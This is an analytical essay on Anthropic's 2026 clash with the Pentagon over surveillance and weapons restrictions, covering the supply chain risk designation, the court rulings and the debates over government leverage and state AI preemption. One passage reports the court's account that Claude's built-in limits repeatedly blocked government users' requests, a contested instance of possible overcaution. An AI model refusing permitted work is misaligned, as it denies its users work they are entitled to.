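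Later events have supported this reply. Wiblin predicted that Anthropic would probably win a preliminary injunction, and it did the next day. In August the court found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's protected speech, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026). Quartz's *The standoff between Anthropic and the Pentagon* describes an email, later used as evidence in the case, which suggested that the two sides were "very close" to a deal even as the Pentagon was finalizing the designation. The email also fits Wiblin's reading, because it makes the label look like a bargaining chip.

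Wiblin was too hopeful about the rest of the industry. He estimated that about 90 percent of it opposed the use of the designation, but that opposition didn't stop companies from taking the work. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing its own Pentagon deal. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't cave, and that it then quietly signed. It was reasonable to think that Anthropic could refuse and survive, but it may have been naive to expect its refusal to keep frontier AI out of the uses it objected to.

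The third charge is that the refusal was undemocratic. Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He argues that even a harmless-sounding term like "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and Anthropic's terms would give the company some say in that. Wiblin replies that democracy lets elected leaders decide on national security, but doesn't oblige anyone to supply whatever they want on terms they set alone. He adds that the contract didn't let Anthropic suddenly cut the military off, and that a wise defense secretary might welcome limits on a less scrupulous successor.

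Wiblin is right that nobody has a democratic duty to sell. His other evidence, a YouGov/Economist poll, is weaker. It found that Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company restrictions on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. But public support doesn't give a company authority, and Wiblin would hardly have told Anthropic to give in if the poll had gone the other way. Wiblin also doesn't rebut Luckey's point about interpretation. A right not to sell allows a company to walk away, but doesn't obviously allow it to stay on as a supplier and help decide what "mass surveillance" means. Wiblin accepts that this could be a reasonable ground for ending the contract.

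### Who gave Anthropic the authority?

People who dislike the Pentagon's conduct can share Luckey's concern. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor and former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, finds something to admire in the refusal but is still alarmed by it. In *I've been studying Big Tech for a long time* (Sylvain, 2026), he calls it "upside down" for a democracy to depend on a contractor's moral compass, because the company could change its mind tomorrow. Anthropic has amended a core safety principle, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

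Political equality is a deeper problem. An ordinary citizen who opposes a surveillance program has one vote and can protest, while the head of an AI company may be able to delay the program by refusing to renew a contract. Sempill traces an old strand of thought about the rule of law which holds that large corporations threaten liberty much as states do and need similar limits. Anthropic was worth $380 billion at the time of the dispute, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, so it is only partly comparable to an individual with a conscience.

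Anthropic's restrictions on weapons and surveillance rest on different grounds. On weapons, Amodei says in an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026) that today's models are "nowhere near reliable enough". A manufacturer that says its product isn't safe for a particular job is offering expertise, and an elected official's order can't make the product more reliable. IHRB's *Anthropic's line in the sand* argues along these lines. It agrees that decisions about war belong to elected governments, but says the company should still hold firm because nobody knows enough about what AI can do. The surveillance restriction is harder to defend this way, because Claude would probably be quite good at surveillance and Anthropic's objection is political.

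For surveillance, the better answer is that a company's refusal doesn't bind anyone else. The government can go to another supplier or ask Congress for a law, and voters can judge the result. This argument holds if the company can't block those alternatives, so again a refusal is easiest to justify when the company has little leverage.

### Why not rely on the law instead?

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who have written a book on AI and democracy, think both sides of the dispute were behaving like ordinary market participants until the Pentagon began making vindictive threats. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), they call Amodei's stance "primarily posturing". Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it took a $200 million defense partnership, and when it signed up with Palantir, a surveillance contractor, in 2024. Top models perform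 similarly, with users preferring the best one to the tenth best only about six times out of ten, so a reputation for morality is worth money.

They want Congress to restrict any military activities the public finds unacceptable and to strengthen the legal protections around procurement so that the government can't bully its suppliers.

The defenders can accept nearly all of this. A restriction that began as marketing binds the customer just as much as a sincere one, and a company that profits from its principles may keep them longer. The commercial evidence is also mixed. OpenAI saw a nearly 300 percent jump in uninstalls after its deal, but Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs thought that losing the Pentagon and the contractors around it could devastate the company, which is a lot to risk for marketing alone. New laws would take time, and somebody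 has to decide what to sell in the meantime. Stronger procurement protections, which are half of the remedy, would make it safer for companies to refuse.

Sanders and Schneier's point that models are interchangeable is a stronger objection, but it weakens both sides of the argument. If the Pentagon can easily switch to another developer, Anthropic's refusal protects hardly anyone, and Anthropic can't extract many favors either. Alexander had heard that switching would be a nuisance because Anthropic was the only top developer already connected to classified systems. If so, a refusal would have some force until a rival got connected.

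Strover, a communication scholar, doubts that the dispute was much of a break with the past, and she finds "no real hero" in it. American technology companies have long worked with the defense establishment, and their quarrels with government are partly negotiations over the terms on which they can operate and how far the state will help them make money. She cites broadcasting, where the United States was unusual in building a wholly commercial system. When the quarrel began, the Defense Department was already using Claude widely, and surveillance was already normal. About 77 percent of police departments in American cities of more than a million people use predictive policing tools, which forecast crime from data. Strover wants democratic publics to set the terms, and mentions the public AI models that Canada and Switzerland are trying out.

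Defenders can answer that a company has to work with the government before its refusal can matter, because otherwise it has nothing to withhold. Widespread surveillance also makes Anthropic's restriction more useful, because police and data brokers already hold the records that an AI model would combine. A company that cooperates on one contract and refuses another hasn't necessarily traded anything.

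### Whether refusals come without favors

Nearly everyone on both sides objects to the Pentagon's retaliation, and few would leave surveillance policy to Anthropic forever. They disagree about whether the public can benefit from a company's refusals without the government also doing the company favors. Defenders have to believe that this is possible. Strover's history suggests that refusals and favors come out of the same bargaining, so a government that depends on a company enough to respect its refusals will also look after its business.

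The law can to some extent separate the power to refuse from the power to win favors. If the courts protect companies that refuse, even a small developer with no leverage can say no, and it will have nothing to trade for favors. But the government will then buy from someone else. Only a supplier that is hard to replace can stop a surveillance program by refusing, and that supplier could ask for a great deal in return for changing its mind.

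Anthropic's requests to governments up to June 2026 included transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's effects on jobs, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). Some critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, say its safety advocacy is an attempt to capture regulators. Asking for these policies while refusing the Pentagon isn't a trade, though it would become one if Anthropic offered to relax its restrictions in exchange for any of them.

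## The case that governments have more leverage than companies: the 2026 conflicts with Anthropic

One view is that the government has nearly all the leverage, whereas Anthropic's critics and defenders both assume that a company can hurt a government by refusing it. The government can cancel a company's contracts, bar it from new ones, scare off its other customers, require a license for what it sells, or force it to supply the product, while the company can only refuse to sell. On this view, people who worry about AI developers extracting favors from Washington are wrong about which side can pressure the other.

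The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a good test, because the government tried or threatened most of these things against one company within a week. The lawsuits also made private emails and internal memos public. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If governments have more leverage than companies, the Pentagon should have got what it wanted from Anthropic, or at least made refusing so damaging that the company backed down.

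### The contract and the ultimatum

By 2025 Claude was well established in the government. Intelligence and defense agencies had used it since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

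The military's version of Anthropic's usage policy was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see directly how the military used Claude, and it had no technical way to enforce the policy.

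In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. The Pentagon had therefore won most of what it asked for before it made any threats. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause added to every Pentagon contract for AI services, which must have left his negotiators little room to compromise on the remaining two restrictions.

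Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft language from early December to early March. Lin describes the exchange as respectful. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that he had many other vendors, none of whom would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply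 Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats, the designation and the Defense Production Act, don't fit together very well. The Pentagon had reason to compel Anthropic only if other vendors couldn't easily replace Claude. Perhaps Hegseth was just listing everything he could do. But he chose the designation, even though the Act was the one tool that might have got him Claude on his own terms.

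Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company wasn't helpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

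### Four dates and two designations

Accounts of the dispute date the designation differently because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on February 27. The formal letter is dated March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. The Pentagon publicly confirmed the designation on March 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it didn't receive a written determination, also dated March 3, until March 19. March 3 is the right date for legal purposes, but the practical effects began on February 27, when agencies started switching Claude off.

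There were also two designations, each under a different law. Congress wrote the first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it feared attacks on military systems through a globalized technology industry. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to its use. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in California and one in Washington. The cases had opposite outcomes, which is why headlines from August and September seem to contradict each other.

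The designation took very little work. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Pentagon regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while negotiating the contract. He also wrote the email saying that a deal was "very close," which he sent on March 4, the day after the date on the designation.

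Lin thought the email suggested that the official reasons were a pretext. In her view, the record plausibly showed that officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. Because the government could impose the penalty with a four-page memo, it could punish the company first and negotiate afterward.

### How much the threat was worth

The Pentagon's spending on Claude was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Anthropic told the District Court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The loss in 2026 revenue would be at least twenty times the agreement's yearly ceiling. These are Anthropic's own estimates, made in a lawsuit where it had to show harm, so they may be high. But more than a hundred business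 customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The 2026 conflicts with Anthropic are the best evidence that governments have more leverage than companies. The Pentagon's power came less from its own purchases than from its influence over the many companies that sell to it, all of which might drop Anthropic to be safe. The worked example implies that a company should make concessions when it faces that kind of penalty from a customer with other suppliers.

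Anthropic made no concessions on the two restrictions. It may have cared about them more than the money, but it also thought the threat had no legal force. It told Hegseth that he had no statutory authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and that it would challenge any designation in court.

That was mostly right. Justice Department lawyers soon read the designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had, according to a law firm's note, Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The government lawyers said military contractors could keep using Claude for their other customers. Under a general license, a contractor could even use it to write software for a national security system without breaching the section 3252 designation.

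The ban on "any commercial activity" threatened Anthropic's customers for about a month, until Lin suspended it. The government later cited Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation to argue that the company hadn't really suffered. Lin answered that the growth came while her injunction was protecting the company. Such a threat works as long as customers believe it, and a supplier without the money or lawyers to get to court within days might have failed within that month.

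### Two courts and two answers

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that restored the status quo from before Trump's post. Lin (2026) added that the Pentagon didn't have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had gone to war with Iran just after Trump's order. From April on, a court order protected Anthropic from the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon continued to exclude it under the 2018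 law.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of title 10 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked, March 26 | Left in force, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Illegal, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |
| Reason for the exclusion, as the judges saw it | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

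In August, Lin ruled against the government on nearly every claim. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the evidence showed that once Anthropic delivers a model to a military system, the model doesn't change, and the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. By the summer the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere mid-operation, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

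Officials' remaining argument was that they couldn't trust a company that had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for its public statements violated the First Amendment. She also found that the company should have had a chance to respond before losing its right to compete for government work.

The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company wouldn't accept the disputed contract term, which the Pentagon considered essential, and not because it supported AI regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the court's observation that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation.

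Lin had looked at similar evidence and found it unconvincing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident Michael cited about a military operation was a remark by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

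The government's side has a better argument than the one about sabotage. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Michael said that in December Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call it in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. If that's accurate, a commander might have had to phone a company during an emergency, which any military would dislike. That is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which nobody disputes it may do, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes boots for the Army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

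The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law may outlast the dispute. The law covers suppliers who might "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this language describes actors with hostile intent. The majority read "manipulate" to mean operate or control something skillfully, and held that the question was what Anthropic does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about people who subvert systems by deception.

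She also said, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the majority's reading makes any contractor a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so it has reasons to sound alarmed, but the inference seems fair. Before this ruling, a company that insisted on a use restriction risked losing the sale, but now the restriction itself can justify labeling the company a supply chain risk. This is probably the government's largest gain in leverage all year, though it isn't final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

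### How long it took to replace Claude

Civilian agencies moved quickly to drop Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, State Department staff got instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. Either these agencies didn't need Claude very badly, or they feared the president more than they minded the inconvenience. Either explanation would mean that Anthropic had little leverage over them.

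The Pentagon took much longer. On March 5 its chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported on September 11 that the department had nearly finished removing Anthropic's products from its classified systems.

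The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), summarizing the BBC's account in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, puts the delay in removing them at about two months. The removal was delayed because Claude was built into so many systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence. The delay looks more like five weeks if counted from the 180-day deadline, and the switch took around seven months.

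It is less clear when the Pentagon formally ended the $200 million agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the March 4 letter, but government lawyers later argued that Anthropic hadn't yet lost its federal contracts. Lin said her injunction was the reason it hadn't. By October the Pentagon had no use left for the agreement, so whether it had formally ended hardly mattered.

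Anthropic had the most leverage during those seven months, when the Pentagon was fighting a war using a model it had promised to get rid of and couldn't yet replace. Anthropic couldn't have switched Claude off, but it could have withdrawn its engineers and refused to supply newer models, then set conditions for resuming both.

Instead, Amodei (2026) promised on March 5, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that Anthropic would keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post attacking the Pentagon and OpenAI. Trump's threat of criminal consequences gave him a strong reason to be helpful, but he had already been offering to help with a transition before Trump made it.

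Anthropic may have been protecting its reputation with other customers, or its chances in court. Those motives would still count against the theory that companies will use their leverage. A supplier that pressured an army for concessions in wartime would probably lose its court case, many of its staff and most of its supporters in Congress. A company may therefore have the most to lose from using its leverage when the government most needs its model.

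### The government comes back for Mythos

On April 7, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use a powerful new model called Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and it then gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss "opportunities for collaboration". Anthropic described the talks to the District Court as "productive and constructive".

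News reports that Lin cites suggest that agencies were keen to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The White House budget office was setting up protocols so that agencies could start using it. NASA was deploying Mythos weeks after cutting off at least some access to Claude. The National Security Agency, the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service, was also deploying it, while other parts of the department were removing Anthropic's older models.

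This was a good time for Anthropic to ask for favors. The government had approached it about a model that officials apparently couldn't match elsewhere, nine days after the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. In describing the talks, Lin mentions no request from Anthropic for an end to the designation or for help with state laws, safety rules or chip exports. Lin does say that Anthropic spent substantial resources on securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers.

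That account rests on a declaration from Anthropic, which had every reason to present the talks as friendly cooperation. Anthropic was suing to overturn the designation, and Amodei may well have raised the subject in the talks. But if he made access to Mythos conditional on relief, it didn't work. The government kept defending the designation in both courts. In early June it gave Anthropic its decision on whether to reconsider the exclusion, and the litigation continued.

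The government got the model it wanted, but Anthropic failed to get the label removed. On the linkage test, there is no public evidence that either side tied the two together.

Anthropic gained indirectly from the talks. Lin treated them as evidence that officials didn't really regard the company as a saboteur, since they had invited it to help protect sensitive networks. Officials who need a supplier's product will find it harder to tell a judge that the supplier is dangerous. This constrains retaliation, and Anthropic didn't have to ask for it. The constraint is limited, though, since the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon anyway.

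The Mythos episode also complicates Hegseth's boast about his many other vendors. He turned out to be right that they could do the work Claude was doing in February, though the switch was slow. The Pentagon's alternatives to Anthropic's older models improved all year, but its alternatives to Mythos were poor, at least for a while. A new model with unusual abilities can make its developer hard to replace again within weeks, even for a government that has just worked hard to replace it.

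### Models that nobody can withdraw

Governments can also use open-weight models as a substitute, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No company can take such a model back once an agency has downloaded it, which makes it close to ideal for an official whose main complaint about Anthropic is that it might say no.

How much this helps depends on the job. If an open-weight model is good enough, even though it trails the best closed ones, then most of the work of switching is adapting systems and getting clearances. A government could reduce that work in advance by designing its systems to accept more than one model. The supplier's leverage would then depend mostly on work the government can do itself.

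Other jobs need the newest model. An agency defending networks against attackers who have the latest models wants the latest model too. Average benchmark scores don't show which model can find a flaw that the others miss. Nobody outside Anthropic could use Mythos when the company first briefed officials about it. A developer's strongest bargaining position may come from a model it hasn't released, because that model may have no substitute.

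A smaller country without its own frontier developer may prefer an open-weight Chinese model to a closed American one because the developer can't take the open model away. The country would then have a better alternative than the Pentagon has, at least for civilian work, but it would be much less able to retaliate if an American company turned it down.

### When the government wants a company to stop

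In the disputes over Claude and Mythos, the government wanted to use a model, but it might also want developers to refrain from some kinds of work. For example, an intelligence agency might want AI companies to stop looking for weaknesses in widely used encryption. The agency would probably depend on the companies to tell it what they had already found, and they would presumably disclose less if officials punished them for what they disclosed.

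When the Pentagon wanted a model, each additional developer improved its position by giving it another company to turn to if one refused. But more developers would make it harder for an agency to restrain the whole industry, because each could reasonably say that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Open-weight developers would make restraint even harder, since nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

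A government that took the threat seriously enough could ask Congress for the power to stop the research, but that power wouldn't apply to developers abroad.

### What each side could obtain

The Pentagon eventually got rid of Anthropic and found other suppliers, who had seen what happened when Anthropic refused its demands. It also won a ruling that makes use restrictions riskier for every defense contractor. But none of its threats, including one that Anthropic estimated would cost it billions of dollars, got the Pentagon Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

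Any leverage Anthropic had was enough to survive a fight with the government, but not to gain anything from it. The company kept its two restrictions and a court order against the government-wide ban. It lost the Pentagon's business, even though it was the hardest supplier to remove, and it failed to get the second designation lifted even while officials were seeking its newest model.

The view that governments have nearly all the leverage is therefore about half right. The government was much better at excluding a company than at making one cooperate, and that difference depended heavily on the courts. Without Lin's injunction, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings might have forced Anthropic to give in within months. In a country with less independent judges, the government probably would have nearly all the leverage.

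The events also don't refute the worry about favors, because Anthropic was an unusual company. It refused openly, on a subject its leaders cared about, and the administration already disliked it. A developer on good terms with the same officials would have found it much easier to ask for something. The government also learned in April that it may want a model from a company it can punish but can't command. The next time that happens, an official could try to avoid seven months in court by offering the company something it wants.

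## The campaign to override state AI laws

AI companies have asked for federal preemption of state AI laws more openly than for any other favor, and they began well before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. President Trump agreed with them and tried to act against state laws without waiting for Congress. At the end of November 2026, the companies still didn't have the statute they wanted.

### OpenAI's offer to the White House

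In early 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a national strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. It received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. OpenAI (2025) submitted a 15-page response on March 13 that put federal preemption of state AI laws first.

OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. Officials would learn about the risks and abilities of new models and could test them on secure federal premises. Companies that joined would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability. That protection would include preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, and OpenAI gave California's SB 1047 as an example.

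OpenAI called this an exchange in which the government would get access to models and companies would get relief from state AI bills, of which OpenAI counted 781 introduced so far that year. The number is misleading because it covers every AI-related bill, while the detailed proposal would override only rules about frontier model security, and only for participating companies.

The submission also had four other groups of requests:

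- On copyright, OpenAI wanted the government to protect developers' ability to train on copyrighted works as "fair use", which needs no permission from the owner.
- On energy and construction, it asked for tax credits, loans, faster permits and priority access to equipment such as gas turbines and transformers.
- On exports, it wanted to keep a three-tier system of controls but move more countries into the top tier, and to lift the caps on how much computing power those countries could buy.
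- On federal adoption, it wanted quicker security approvals, which it said took 12 to 18 months, and faster clearances for AI companies.

OpenAI mostly argued for these requests by pointing to China, and it didn't make access to its models conditional on any of them. Contracts are a partial exception, since an easier path to them was one of the rewards for joining the partnership. The submission calls it a democratic principle to prevent governments from using AI to control their citizens, but none of its requests would have limited what American agencies could do with a model.

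The preemption request is still the closest thing in writing to the conditional trade that the linkage test is meant to detect. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reported it as relief in return for voluntary access. But it was a very weak threat, because OpenAI didn't say it would withhold anything if the government refused. It described the partnership as "purely voluntary and optional" and as the extension of an existing tradition, which suggests that the government was already getting some access without giving anything in return. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the office that received the offer couldn't accept it.

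Google also asked for preemption of state rules on frontier AI in its submission. Google and OpenAI could both show officials an advanced model, so officials could easily have replaced either company as a source of information. The White House also needed little persuading. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, a commentary sympathetic to the request, called it bold but unsurprising because a January executive order had already set out to remove burdens on the private sector.

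### The ten-year moratorium

In Congress's first attempt to override state AI laws, the House put a provision into Trump's tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing them for ten years. The provision didn't require developers to share their models, which OpenAI had offered to do in return, or to do anything else. There was also no federal AI law to replace the state ones.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) cited the ban's survival into late June as proof of the industry's growing power. The ban was a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Palmer Luckey, who later objected to a company setting terms for the military, used X to urge Republicans to keep it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined the campaign on social media, and White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael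 Kratsios praised the idea.

Most companies left the lobbying to trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce, as the bargaining theory predicts when a favor would benefit every competitor.

Republicans could pass the tax bill without Democratic votes as long as they lost no more than three of their own senators. At least four had doubts about the ban. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect a state law that shields musicians from unauthorized AI imitations, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had vowed to remove the ban. The conservative Heritage Foundation opposed it, as did officials in all 50 states. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save it by letting states keep "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on general consumer protection.

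The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin probably exaggerates the opposition. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, for example, had complained only that a decade "might be a little long", and senators who liked the moratorium had little reason to go on record for it once it was sure to lose. Less than a week earlier, the head of AI policy at an industry-backed institute had given it "a real shot" at passing.

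### Trying to do it without Congress

Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 used federal funding as well as the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws. It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money from BEAD, the federal broadband program, that doesn't go toward building networks. A state could still keep its AI law if it gave up that money.

The most persistent legal critic has been the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote within days that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That is correct, but the order mostly directs lawyers to challenge state laws in court, and a court can strike down a law if the lawyers find a good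 constitutional argument against it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That may be too broad, since binding federal regulations can sometimes override state law, but a policy statement isn't a binding regulation. Congress also hasn't passed an AI statute for Colorado's law to obstruct, so the FTC would have to find the conflict in older, more general law.

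Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought over it. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but this is the best evidence that federal pressure can weaken a state law even when the legal theory is untested. xAI applied its pressure by suing, without having to withhold a model from anyone.

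Six months after the order, other states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). CCIA, the trade association that backed Anthropic in court, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it.

The White House had meanwhile gone back to Congress with its March 20, 2026, framework, which EPIC called "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach" might end up in court. So at least part of the industry wanted the national rule to be lenient as well as uniform.

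Some members of Congress wanted a strict national rule. Blackburn, who had helped kill the moratorium, proposed "one federal rulebook for AI" in March. Biometric Update reports that it would put a duty of care on developers and require safeguards for children. It would also end Section 230, the law that generally shields online platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. Blackburn had apparently been willing to override state laws all along, but only in exchange for federal rules that companies like Meta would strongly oppose.

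### From a ceiling to a floor

The first bipartisan House attempt came on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act. The draft was 269 pages long and had three Republican and three Democratic backers, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would override state laws on AI development for three years and impose new federal duties.

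The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains which state laws the draft would have overridden. One was a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have limited transparency reporting to the largest developers, on the grounds that California's law also burdens startups and open-source projects. Voluntary standards would have replaced part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, video and audio. Both changes would have reduced developers' obligations.

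The draft was much tougher on catastrophic risks. It would have turned the main safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce. It would also have raised the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing center from $15 million to $100 million. States could still have regulated how people use AI products after release.

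Consumer groups opposed the preemption clause. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Some conservatives disliked it too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress should instead pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

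The sponsors did roughly that in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. The bill applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. States couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their own purchasing rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

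The proposal would require more of developers than any earlier one. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organization to check their safety measures continually. The commerce secretary could order a suspension of a model's development or use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only on new evidence. Defying it could cost $10 million per violation per day.

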